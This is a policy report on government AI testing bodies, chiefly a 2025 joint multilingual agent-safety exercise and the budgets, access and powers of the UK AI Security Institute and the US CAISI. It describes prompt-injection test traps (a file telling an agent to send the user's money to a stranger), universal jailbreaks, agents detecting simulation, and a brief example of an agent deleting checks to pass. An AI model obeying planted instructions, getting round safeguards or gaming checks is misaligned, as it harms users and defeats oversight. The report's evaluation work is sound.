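The July 2025 exercise had two parts. The UK led the tests on cyberattacks, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran them, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe in detail. Those tests went as follows:

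1. The institutes took tasks from seven public test sets, and Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. They turned many questions into orders, so that "how can I do this" became "do this for me".
2. They built simulated tools, such as a fake GitHub search, so that an agent could not cause real harm.
3. They translated the material from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, which gave 156 tasks and 132 tools in each language.
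4. Singapore ran two models on every task. The report calls them only Model A, a larger closed model, and Model B, a smaller one whose weights anyone can download.
5. Two other AI models judged whether the agents had behaved safely. People from the institutes judged the same runs, and their verdicts determined the scores.

Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport, and an agent passed by refusing. Others were innocent requests with a trap, such as a file containing a planted instruction to send the user's money to a stranger, and an agent passed by ignoring the instruction. The leak tests also included vague requests, such as sending a document to a person whose name matched several contacts, where the safe response was usually to ask which one.

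Model A passed about 46% of the time on average across the languages, and Model B about 23%. A failure does not necessarily mean that the agent did harm, since it could also fail by refusing a harmless request or being unable to use the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed in execution. The results also need caution because the institutes ran each combination of model and language only once, and some agents detected that they were in a simulation.

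When AI models acted as judges, Model C disagreed with the human judges in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and Model D in 23% to 41%. The AI judges were usually more lenient. For instance, they missed that an agent had begun a harmful task before it stopped to ask a question. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so an evaluator that relied on automatic scoring in those languages could approve a model that native speakers would fail.

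The exercise was meant to improve testing methods, and Seah and colleagues state that the models' scores were not its main focus. They did not name the models, so customers and regulators could not act on the scores. The institutes may have told the developers about the results privately, but the published record does not show that anyone fixed a fault. Any reduction in risk would come later, if evaluators used the better methods and developers acted on the results.

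### Who supplied the capacity

The members supplied the capacity for these tests, and a few supplied most of it. In the fraud and leak tests, Singapore ran the models, wrote the guides for human judges and led the analysis, much as a central secretariat might have done. France ran an extra test on a model it hosted, and Korea checked whether a model's size and settings changed the results.

Each institute probably paid for its own share of the work. Human time was almost certainly the larger expense, because people had to judge the 2,808 runs produced by testing two models on 156 tasks in nine languages. The report lists 70 contributors across both parts of the exercise. Native speakers of Kiswahili or Telugu who can also judge an AI agent are hard to hire in one place, so the network provided expertise that even a rich institute would have struggled to assemble alone.

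The members did not share the work evenly. Adan and colleagues recorded what each member did in all three exercises and found that the institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya and Canada had no documented runs in any exercise. Kenya wrote new tasks in 2025, but Singapore's instruments scored them. National income cannot fully explain the difference, since Canada is rich, and the documents do not show whether either country wanted to run models.

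This arrangement limits what Kenya can do alone. Its institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but public records show no dedicated computing power. If a new model helped fraudsters in Kiswahili, the institute would know what to look for but might have to ask someone else to run the test. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get direct access to models and lead at least one part of an exercise.

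### Unequal budgets from the start

The first institutes began with very different resources. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, collected the figures that governments had announced by autumn 2024:

| Institute or office | Announced funding |
|---|---|
| UK | £100 million until 2030 |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million to set it up |
| Canada | C$50 million |
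| Singapore | $37 million to set it up in 2022 |
| US | $10 million for 2024/25 |
| Japan, France | Unclear |

The totals cover different periods, so comparing them directly can mislead. Spread evenly over seven years, the UK's sum would be about £14 million a year, not far above the American figure. Even so, the UK had hired dozens of researchers, while the US institute had around a dozen staff.

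More recent evidence suggests that the inequality extends well beyond the network. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), an assessment led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, examined how ready 24 countries were, as of August 2026, to manage the risks of advanced AI. Most had created institutions but were weaker at testing AI and checking compliance. At most seven countries (fewer than 30%) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The assessment relied on public information, so it may have missed confidential arrangements. The World Internet Conference, the China-based organisation that published it, counted companies such as Huawei and Tencent among its contributors.

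### Build shared testing, or stay neutral?

Knight, who heads an American foundation, argued in *The global AI dialogue must build infrastructure, not just consensus* that people should judge the Dialogue's Geneva meeting by the lasting mechanisms it left behind, not by its final declaration. Knight reasoned that a few companies control the talent, computing power and testing ability, so governments depend on information from the firms they are trying to govern, and that countries need independent capacity to test those firms' claims.

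The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* proposes a federation of institutes with common incident-reporting formats and shared testing methods, but no central authority. Institutes and companies now develop their own methods, which makes their results hard to compare. This is a serious difficulty for Kerry and colleagues, because duplicated efforts teach little if nobody can compare the results. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) suggests linking the institutes' network to the UN Panel. The Panel would gain measurements that did not come from developers, and the institutes would gain a link to a body that all UN members support.

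The opposing view is that these forums attract so many members because they cannot enforce anything. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for 134 developing countries, described a fragile balance between scientific independence and political legitimacy. If governments lose confidence in a scientific body, its findings stop influencing them. Kerry and colleagues expected wider groups to find less common ground and deep US-China cooperation in the UN to be limited.

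US behaviour supports this second view. The US refused to sign the statement of the 2025 AI summit in Paris, warning that regulation could hold back innovation. At the next summit, in Delhi in February 2026, it joined 85 other countries in signing a statement that contained only voluntary measures, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). The head of the American delegation said there, "We totally reject global governance of AI". The US, where most of the leading developers are based, would probably not take part in a UN body with power over companies.

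Critics reply that membership on such terms means little. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said American support showed that the Delhi statement was "AI-industry approved". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, was more hopeful. He thought it important that there were any commitments at all, and wanted countries to turn them into binding law.

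Testing does not require enforcement power, which narrows the disagreement. The network's members tested models together without any power over the developers. But a forum can lose its neutrality if it publishes test results that embarrass a member's companies. The network avoided that problem by leaving out the models' names, but this also made the scores useless to buyers. A UN laboratory that ranked American and Chinese models by name would face much stronger objections.

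The UN could avoid most of this conflict by paying for the parts of testing that every country can share, such as tasks in neglected languages, trained human judges and computing time. National regulators would decide what to do about a particular model. The network could start without waiting for the UN by having Kenya run the tasks it writes in the next exercise. This would require a computing budget and access to the models, but no new legal power.

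## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute is a British government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, called it the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. It has no power to compel developers to do anything, but it performs four of the five functions: it tests models, funds outside testing and research, brings other funders together and is drafting standards.

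### From one researcher to more than a hundred

In June 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) employed one AI researcher. The government set up the institute that year, and by May 2024 it had more than 30 technical staff, according to its own progress note. Its advisory board included Yoshua Bengio and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In February 2025 the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and narrowed its remit.

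The institute had over 100 technical staff, according to DSIT's annual report for the year to March 2026 (DSIT, 2026). By then it had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, roughly one a month since its founding, and signed access agreements with the major developers. It had also published Inspect, a free software platform that companies, governments and academics can use to run their own safety tests.

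No statute establishes the institute. In June 2025 it was a directorate of DSIT, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, so its staff were civil servants answering to a minister. Ministers can therefore expand, rename or close it without legislation. ControlAI, a campaign group, noted in a 2025 briefing that the government had promised to turn it from an advisory body into a statutory one. In November 2026 MPs still listed the lack of legal powers over model access as a gap.

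### Which years the money covers

Officials and journalists quote three figures for the institute's budget, and each covers a different period.

| Sum | Announced | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
| £66 million | DSIT's spending plans, October 2025 | One financial year, April 2025 to March 2026 |
| £240 million | Spending Review, June 2025 | Four financial years, April 2026 to March 2030, at £60 million each |
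| £120 million | Treasury, October 2026 | Not stated |

DSIT (2025) plans to cut the annual figure by 9%, from £66 million to £60 million, and then hold it flat. DSIT says in a footnote that the money will "maintain current operations". A flat sum buys a little less each year as prices rise, while developers keep releasing models that are harder to test. These are planned figures, and DSIT warned that it may move money between years. Mint mentioned the £66 million together with the £240 million, but the smaller sum is not a yearly share of the larger one.

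HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes the extra £120 million as an "additional" investment, which implies it comes on top of the £240 million. If the institute spent the extra money evenly over the three full financial years left before April 2030, it would have £100 million a year. Over a longer period, the annual increase would be smaller. The £100 million "until 2030" that Araujo and colleagues recorded in 2024 predates these plans. DSIT budgeted two-thirds of that amount for the institute in 2025/26 alone.

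The same budget also gave large sums to other bodies. A new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for free use of their models. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue. The institute may work closely with both, but their funding does not pay for its tests.

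### What the institute buys

Staff account for most of the cost of testing. The institute has hired senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, which all compete for the same small group of specialists. If each of 100 technical employees cost £200,000 a year, including pensions and office space, the total would be £20 million, leaving more than two-thirds of the 2025/26 budget for support staff, computing and research grants. The true figure could be quite different.

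Computing for the tests looks affordable too. Epoch AI reported a cost of $220,000 for one campaign. At that rate, testing 30 models once each would cost $6.6 million, at most a tenth of one year's budget. The institute's own research also uses computing time.

The institute tests models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI before release under agreements with the companies, according to the Wikiwand encyclopaedia entry *AI Security Institute*. Signing gives a developer free work from specialists, some of whom understand weapons or cyberattacks better than its own staff do, and lets it tell customers that a government has examined the product.

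### One test, from access to fix

The same entry describes a test in which the institute received a model before its launch and examined whether it could help someone develop a biological weapon. The institute found several serious vulnerabilities, and the developer fixed them before launching the model.

This is direct risk reduction in the strict sense. The budget paid for staff with the skills to find the problem, and the access agreement let them examine the model early enough for it to be fixed. But the developer decided whether to fix it. If the developer had launched the model unchanged, the institute could have warned ministers and other agencies but could not have delayed the launch.

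The account is brief and second-hand and does not name the model, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the faults were or how well the repair worked. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes the same process in general terms, with the institute testing models before and after release and developers using its findings to strengthen their safeguards. Some caution is sensible because the government is describing its own programme. As with the Frontier Model Forum, a yearly count of faults reported and fixed would make the claim much easier to check.

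This kind of repair also doesn't last long. The institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, according to *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary by techUK, the British technology industry's trade association. A universal jailbreak gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden question, while an ordinary one might unlock a single answer. After one is patched, there are others to find. Testing a model before launch can therefore make attacks harder, but someone has to test it again afterwards.

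### What the published results show

The institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report* combined results from models up to 2025. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* gives the main findings:

- The length of the cyber tasks that AI systems could complete without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months.
- Models were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge in biology and chemistry.
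- They were also helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that had previously been beyond them.

Computer Weekly reported that in 2025 a model also completed an expert-level cyber task for the first time. A person would need up to ten years' experience to do the same task. Newer models can do more than these figures suggest.

Trend figures help people plan defences, though they do not change the models themselves. One such planner is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, with which the institute coordinates. A hospital network that expects attackers to automate a day's work next year rather than in five years has a reason to fix its systems sooner.

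### The Alignment Project

The institute also funds outside research. Its Challenge Fund offers £5 million in grants of up to £200,000 each for work on AI security, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The Alignment Project is larger and is funded by many donors.

AI alignment aims to make AI systems act as their makers intend. A badly aligned agent told to make a program pass its checks might delete the checks. The institute launched its alignment project in July 2025 with more than £15 million, according to DSIT's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million and for a share of up to £5 million in computing credits from Amazon Web Services. Private investors also offered venture capital to people who wanted to build companies around alignment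 methods.

By February 2026 the total had passed £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists the other backers, which include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, several smaller philanthropic funds, two British public research funders and government bodies from Canada and Australia. The first round supported 60 projects in eight countries. The average award was probably lower than the roughly £450,000 that spending the whole £27 million would have allowed, because the project planned a second round for the summer.

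Pooling money this way lets the institute direct more research than its own budget would cover. The sum is more than twice the size of the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, and a government body leads the effort rather than the companies. The institute's scientists also mentor the grant-holders. This is orchestration in Abbott and colleagues' sense. Developers still have to adopt the resulting methods, and most alignment research is far from a finished product.

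### Taking money from the companies under test

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon all develop AI models and back the project. The institute has agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which raises the concern that it will test donors' models less strictly.

OpenAI is unlikely to be able to use its gift to pressure the institute's testers directly. The gift is about a fifth of the fund but only 9% of one year of the institute's planned budget, and the fund pays outside researchers, while taxpayers pay for the testing. If OpenAI withdrew its money after a harsh report, some universities would lose grants, but the testers would keep their jobs. DSIT also published the size of OpenAI's gift and the names of the other donors, which is more than the UN's scientific panel has disclosed.

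Subtler effects are harder to rule out. Stix's point that whoever pays for commissioned work helps to frame the question applies to the project too. Companies have good reason to pay for alignment research, because a model that does as its makers intend is a better product, but much less reason to pay for research on whether governments should be able to stop a release. A fund that depends on companies will tend towards alignment research, even if every grant is scientifically sound. The project's advisory board also includes a research scientist at Google DeepMind, alongside university researchers and the head of Redwood Research, an independent safety organisation.

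A fair argument for company funding is that the companies create the risk and so should pay towards reducing it, and that refusing their money may reduce the amount of research without making it more independent. The government could keep most of the benefit while limiting conflicts of interest by publishing what each donor gives, as it did for OpenAI, and by separating the staff who choose the grants from the staff who test the models.

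In any case, the companies have a far stronger hold over the institute than their gifts. They decide whether it sees their models.

### How the institute lost its access

The institute's access to models proved fragile in 2026, when the Trump administration restricted foreign access to American ones. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had not shared the latest version of its powerful Mythos model with the institute and had not explained why. In September, Bloomberg reported that the administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models until American authorities judged them secure.

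On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would again see the most powerful models before release. He had lobbied for the change, according to the Telegraph, and credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported that the institute's scientists were already evaluating the latest models after working with developers and the US government. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

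The UK AI Security Institute is the best-funded testing body in the world, with roughly eight times the budget of its American counterpart, but it still lost access to some of the models it was set up to test. Diplomacy restored that access, and another £120 million would not have helped. Its budget did keep staff in place, so testing could restart within days.

### Is it only an adviser?

MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) inquiry praised the institute's expertise but stressed that it is not a regulator. They found that as long as companies cooperate only by choice, the institute cannot count on seeing new models early, hearing about incidents or getting a company to act on a safety concern it disputes. They counted ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of any power to halt a release. Two years earlier, the Ada Lovelace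 Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, had similarly argued in *Safety first?* that the voluntary approach was failing to give proper assurance that AI systems were safe, and had called for new legal powers.

On this view the institute only advises the people who make the decisions. Narayan's October speech supports this. He told developers "do not release the system" if they could not adequately control the risks, which suggests he had no power to stop a release himself. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the speech brought no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers.

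There is also evidence that people with power act on the institute's advice. A developer fixed the biological faults, and the NCSC works with the institute on incidents involving AI agents. In November 2026 the institute wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about the growing risks. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham then told MPs that AI might soon develop with little or no human involvement, set up a cabinet committee on AI that he will chair, and promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He also asked the institute to publish proposed international standards and offered its expertise to other countries.

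How much of that the letter achieved is uncertain. Commentators in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026) credited both the letter and a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays most of Britain's benefits. The attack may well have mattered more. Still, ministers needed someone inside government to explain what the attack meant, and three years earlier DSIT had only one AI researcher.

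No developer in these examples gave up a release because the institute objected, so they don't test its influence when a lot of money is at stake. Fixing a fault before launch takes some engineering time and protects the developer's reputation, but delaying a flagship model for three months could cost a great deal. The institute's advice seems to work when following it takes little money or effort. The MPs are right that good relations are not enough when it takes more.

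### Giving someone the power to stop a release

ControlAI wanted to make the institute itself the regulator, with authority to enforce safety standards on frontier developers, but the MPs want a separate regulator. That regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service (Society for Computers & Law, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*). The institute would supply the technical evidence, and ministers would decide how much risk was acceptable.

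The separate regulator is the better design, because developers may share more with testers who cannot punish them. But if a company knows that the institute's findings go straight to a regulator that can ban its product, it has nearly as much reason to hold back as if the two were one body. The plan works only if access becomes compulsory at the same time, which the MPs also recommended. Even then, the law has limited reach, since most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China and Britain could punish them mainly through their British sales.

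The trade association techUK had asked for more money for the institute in its budget submission, and its *Budget Bytes* (2026) called the £120 million "a welcome win". techUK values the institute as a source of expertise and influence. But industry can comfortably support a tester with no powers, so its support is weak evidence of how companies would treat one with powers.

The government took a smaller step in October 2026, when it proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security rules for essential services. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to understand AI cyber incidents and prevent repeats, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as far broader. On that reading, if an energy company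 or data centre used a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier wherever it was based. The government could then inspect the developer, require tests and impose sanctions for refusal.

Smith objected that Parliament would have almost no time to examine such a power, and that Britain depends on foreign models it cannot risk driving away. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Those delays matter, but they are modest, and they suggest that developers accept a good deal of regulation before they abandon a large market. If the broad reading is correct, the clause would give the government a legal basis for the tests that the institute now runs by invitation.

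## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and its industry consortium

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's AI testing office. Like the British institute, it tests advanced models under voluntary agreements and cannot order a developer to change anything. Its budget is much smaller than the British institute's, although most of the leading developers are headquartered in the United States. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

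### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration announced the centre in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and standards and does not regulate companies. According to NIST (2023), the institute would work with other agencies to evaluate AI's capabilities and risks, and with allied countries to align testing methods.

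A measurement agency is a sensible place for people who design tests, but the Commerce Department is a less obvious one. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out that the department's main job is to promote economic growth, which can conflict with safety.

The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, dropping the word "safety". In September 2026 Trump began calling AI "super intelligence", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, and the Commerce Department adopted the term. NIST's general web page on AI, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence*. The centre had become CAISSI by 28 October, when Scale, an AI company, published a chemistry benchmark under a partnership with it (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)).

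Despite the name changes, the centre's testing and research had continued much as they had under Biden, two people familiar with it told Transformer in July 2026.

### The consortium

NIST announced a consortium alongside the institute. NIST's founding notice for the consortium, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), offered a "convening space" where companies, universities, non-profits and public bodies could share information and do joint research. The notice set nine tasks, including benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, guidance on red teaming and tools for authenticating digital content.

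The consortium started in early 2024 with about 200 members and had more than 290 by December. NIST (2024) listed Amazon, Anthropic and Apple among the first members, along with Bank of America, the evaluator Apollo Research and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, America's main trade union federation. The Frontier Model Forum has only six members, all developers, so the consortium hears from many more of the people who buy AI or work alongside it.

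Members sign a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract between a federal laboratory and outside partners. Under US law, the laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities to such an agreement, but not money. In the founding notice, NIST asks members for expertise, models, data, infrastructure and meeting space, and does not mention a fee or a common fund. In practice, members pay for their own participation and NIST pays the staff who organise it. This costs the government little, but the work gets done only if members assign people to it, and large companies have the most people to spare.

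### What the consortium has produced

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* describes what members presented when they first met in person, in December 2024:

- findings on a template that companies could use to report voluntarily how they manage the risks of generative AI;
- lessons on testing whether models help people make chemical or biological weapons;
- an assessment of the difficulties of protecting models from deliberate misuse.

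Little news of the consortium followed until 29 May 2026, when NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and invited new members. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that it had never been clear what the group was doing, because NIST had not published records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. That is slightly too harsh given the account of the 2024 meeting, though it gives topics and few results.

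NIST's documents differ on whether work had stopped. NIST (2026) described the consortium's research as ongoing in the May notice, but two months later NIST wrote in its *AI Consortium FAQs* that it expected activities to "resume in earnest in August 2026". The restarted consortium has six task groups. One is reviving earlier work on chemical and biological security, and another works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on weaknesses such as leaks of sensitive information.

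The group most likely to affect many systems writes "zero drafts", early versions of testing standards that NIST will submit to private standards bodies. But these bodies work slowly, and developers don't have to adopt their standards.

The consortium has also become less open. NIST promised "open and transparent" work in the founding notice, but the application page it updated in October 2026 omits those words, and NIST now promises a full list of activities only to members. It asks applicants for expertise in security vulnerabilities rather than in safety, fairness or red teaming. Members may publicly describe their role only in wording NIST has approved, and NIST wants to clear their opinion articles. NIST has a fair reason to stop companies from presenting membership as an endorsement of their products, but it could do that without hiding the list of projects. The consortium still exists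 and is recruiting, but outsiders can't tell how much it does.

### Testing by agreement

The centre tests models under agreements with individual developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, and the centre renegotiated the earlier agreements to match the new administration's priorities.

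By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provided versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers could measure what a model would do for someone who had bypassed its safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which the centre convenes on AI and national security. NIST says this work drives "voluntary product improvements".

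The centre also works through partners. In 2026 it teamed up with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems without exposing confidential data, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). Another partner, Scale, built DualChem, a benchmark that should help government agencies judge the chemistry risk a model poses. The centre orchestrates this work on a small budget, relying on a partner for a test that its own staff might not have had time to build.

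### Six times or eight times the money?

The centre received $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer reported that the UK institute had almost six times the centre's funding. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026), put the US budget at about one-eighth of the UK's.

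Much of the difference comes from a loan. Transformer counted about $15 million for the centre in 2026, because it added half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. The Associated Press counted only the yearly $10 million. The British figure also varies, from £66 million in 2025/26 to a planned £60 million a year afterwards. At about $1.33 to the pound, the possible ratios are:

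| UK budget | Against $10 million | Against $15 million |
|---|---|---|
| £66 million (about $88 million) | 8.8 times | 5.9 times |
| £60 million (about $80 million) | 8 times | 5.3 times |

"Almost six" fits the larger British figure and the American total with the loan, while "one-eighth" fits the smaller British figure and the American total without it. The $15 million is the better estimate of what the centre could spend in 2026, but the loan runs out after two years, so the $10 million is the better estimate of what it can plan on. If the extra £120 million raises the UK budget to £100 million a year, that will be about 13 times the American appropriation.

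The gap in staff is smaller than the gap in funding. Transformer reported that the UK institute had more than three times as many people, so it may have up to twice as much money per employee. Some of the UK money pays for research and grants, so the two testing budgets are probably closer than the totals.

Even so, $10 million is a tight budget. If each of the centre's 40 evaluations had cost the $220,000 that Epoch AI reported for one campaign, the computing would have cost $8.8 million, most of a year's appropriation, before salaries. The centre's evaluations were probably cheaper, and perhaps less thorough.

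Pay is another constraint. Michael Kratsios, Trump's top science and technology official, told a House committee in July 2026 that the experts who can test models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted the centre to attract them for "tours of duty" and supported giving it more resources.

### Which institute finds the faults?

When developers release a new model, they publish a system card that describes its abilities, its risks and the tests it went through. Transformer noted that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none that the American centre found.

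This is good evidence that the British tests led to more of the faults that those developers publicly acknowledged. It is weaker evidence that the British testers are better, partly because it covers only two documents. Testers also can't find weaknesses in a model's safeguards if they receive the model without them. If the centre mostly tested such versions, it would have learned how dangerous the models were but found few jailbreaks for a developer to patch. Findings from classified tests may also never appear in public documents.

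Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation. Transformer described the centre's staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI. But the team is small, so it has to choose which models to examine closely, and the larger British team can examine more.

### What more money would not have fixed

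The centre's worst setbacks in 2026 came from leadership turnover more than from its budget. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer reported that this was partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST then became acting director as well, and the centre still had no permanent leader in November.

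In May the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and did not explain why. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, and by August members of Congress were asking why.

The centre's findings counted for little in the decisions on Anthropic's models. The Commerce Department, which houses the centre, formally imposed the export controls on Mythos and Fable. The centre's staff appear to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its technical capabilities. According to Transformer, though, the outcome came from a struggle among people with access to the president, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, his chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the department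 to work with Anthropic on reopening access. The centre also played only a small part when the administration delayed and then approved GPT-5.6.

A $100 million budget would not have kept Burns in his job or required anyone to read a test report before imposing export controls. It might have helped indirectly, since a larger staff can brief more officials and a well-known institution is harder to ignore. But influence seems to depend more on who wants the advice. The UK institute's legal position is no stronger, yet its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI.

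Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The critics have the stronger case as long as the centre publishes nothing, because probably nobody outside government would notice if the White House softened a finding. A minister's office also oversees the British institute, but that institute publishes results that outsiders can compare with other evidence.

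### Four proposals

Members of Congress and the White House have proposed several changes, and each addresses a different weakness.

| Proposal | What it would supply | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | A basis in law and up to $20 million a year | Any duty on developers or officials to act on findings |
| Representative Jay Obernolte's estimate of $100 million a year | Enough money for more staff and wider duties | The same duty |
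| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | An agreed route to early access | Any obligation on developers to use it |
| American AI Security Act | Compulsory access and conditions on release | A role for the centre as reviewer |

H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre into law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A law would make it harder for a later administration to abolish the centre and might help it recruit people who want a stable job. The bill would authorise $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

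Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the bill, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. He proposed that figure in an amendment, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right amount. Transformer's sources attributed the withdrawal to a House rule that stops bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre may hire, a limit that may matter as much as the funding.

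How much money the centre needs depends on its role. At the costs in the hypothetical budget earlier, $20 million would pay for 40 employees and about 45 test campaigns a year, probably more than developers would offer models for. That is enough for a good testing laboratory but not for the wider role that Obernolte wants. A separate draft bill that he wrote with the Democrat Lori Trahan shows what that role could involve. It would authorise $100 million, move the centre out of NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department, and have it license private auditors of AI models. The bill stalled because most Democrats objected to how many state AI laws it would override.

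H.R. 9363 calls only for a study of moving the centre. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, State or War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department. Energy has technical merit as a choice because it has supercomputers and national security experience. But a move would do little about political interference, because the White House, which removed Burns, could remove a director in any department.

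Trump's order of 2 June directs agencies to develop a framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, reported that the order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing or preclearance. The framework could help cooperative developers know in advance how long a government test might take, but a developer in a hurry could skip it.

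### Mandatory reviews by the National Security Agency

The American AI Security Act would remove that choice. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. The process would work as follows:

1. The Commerce Department writes the detailed rules together with the Defense Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other officials.
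2. Before releasing a covered model, or after changing one substantially, the developer gives the NSA access to it and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans.
3. The NSA has 30 days, which it may extend by another 30, to examine whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.
4. The developer generally has to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment.
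5. If the government misses its deadline, the developer may deploy the model anyway.

The deadline protects companies from a government that never answers. It also makes the law's strength depend on the NSA's testing staff, because models would pass by default if the agency had too few specialists to review them. For the law to work, the NSA would therefore need the money and people that the centre has lacked.

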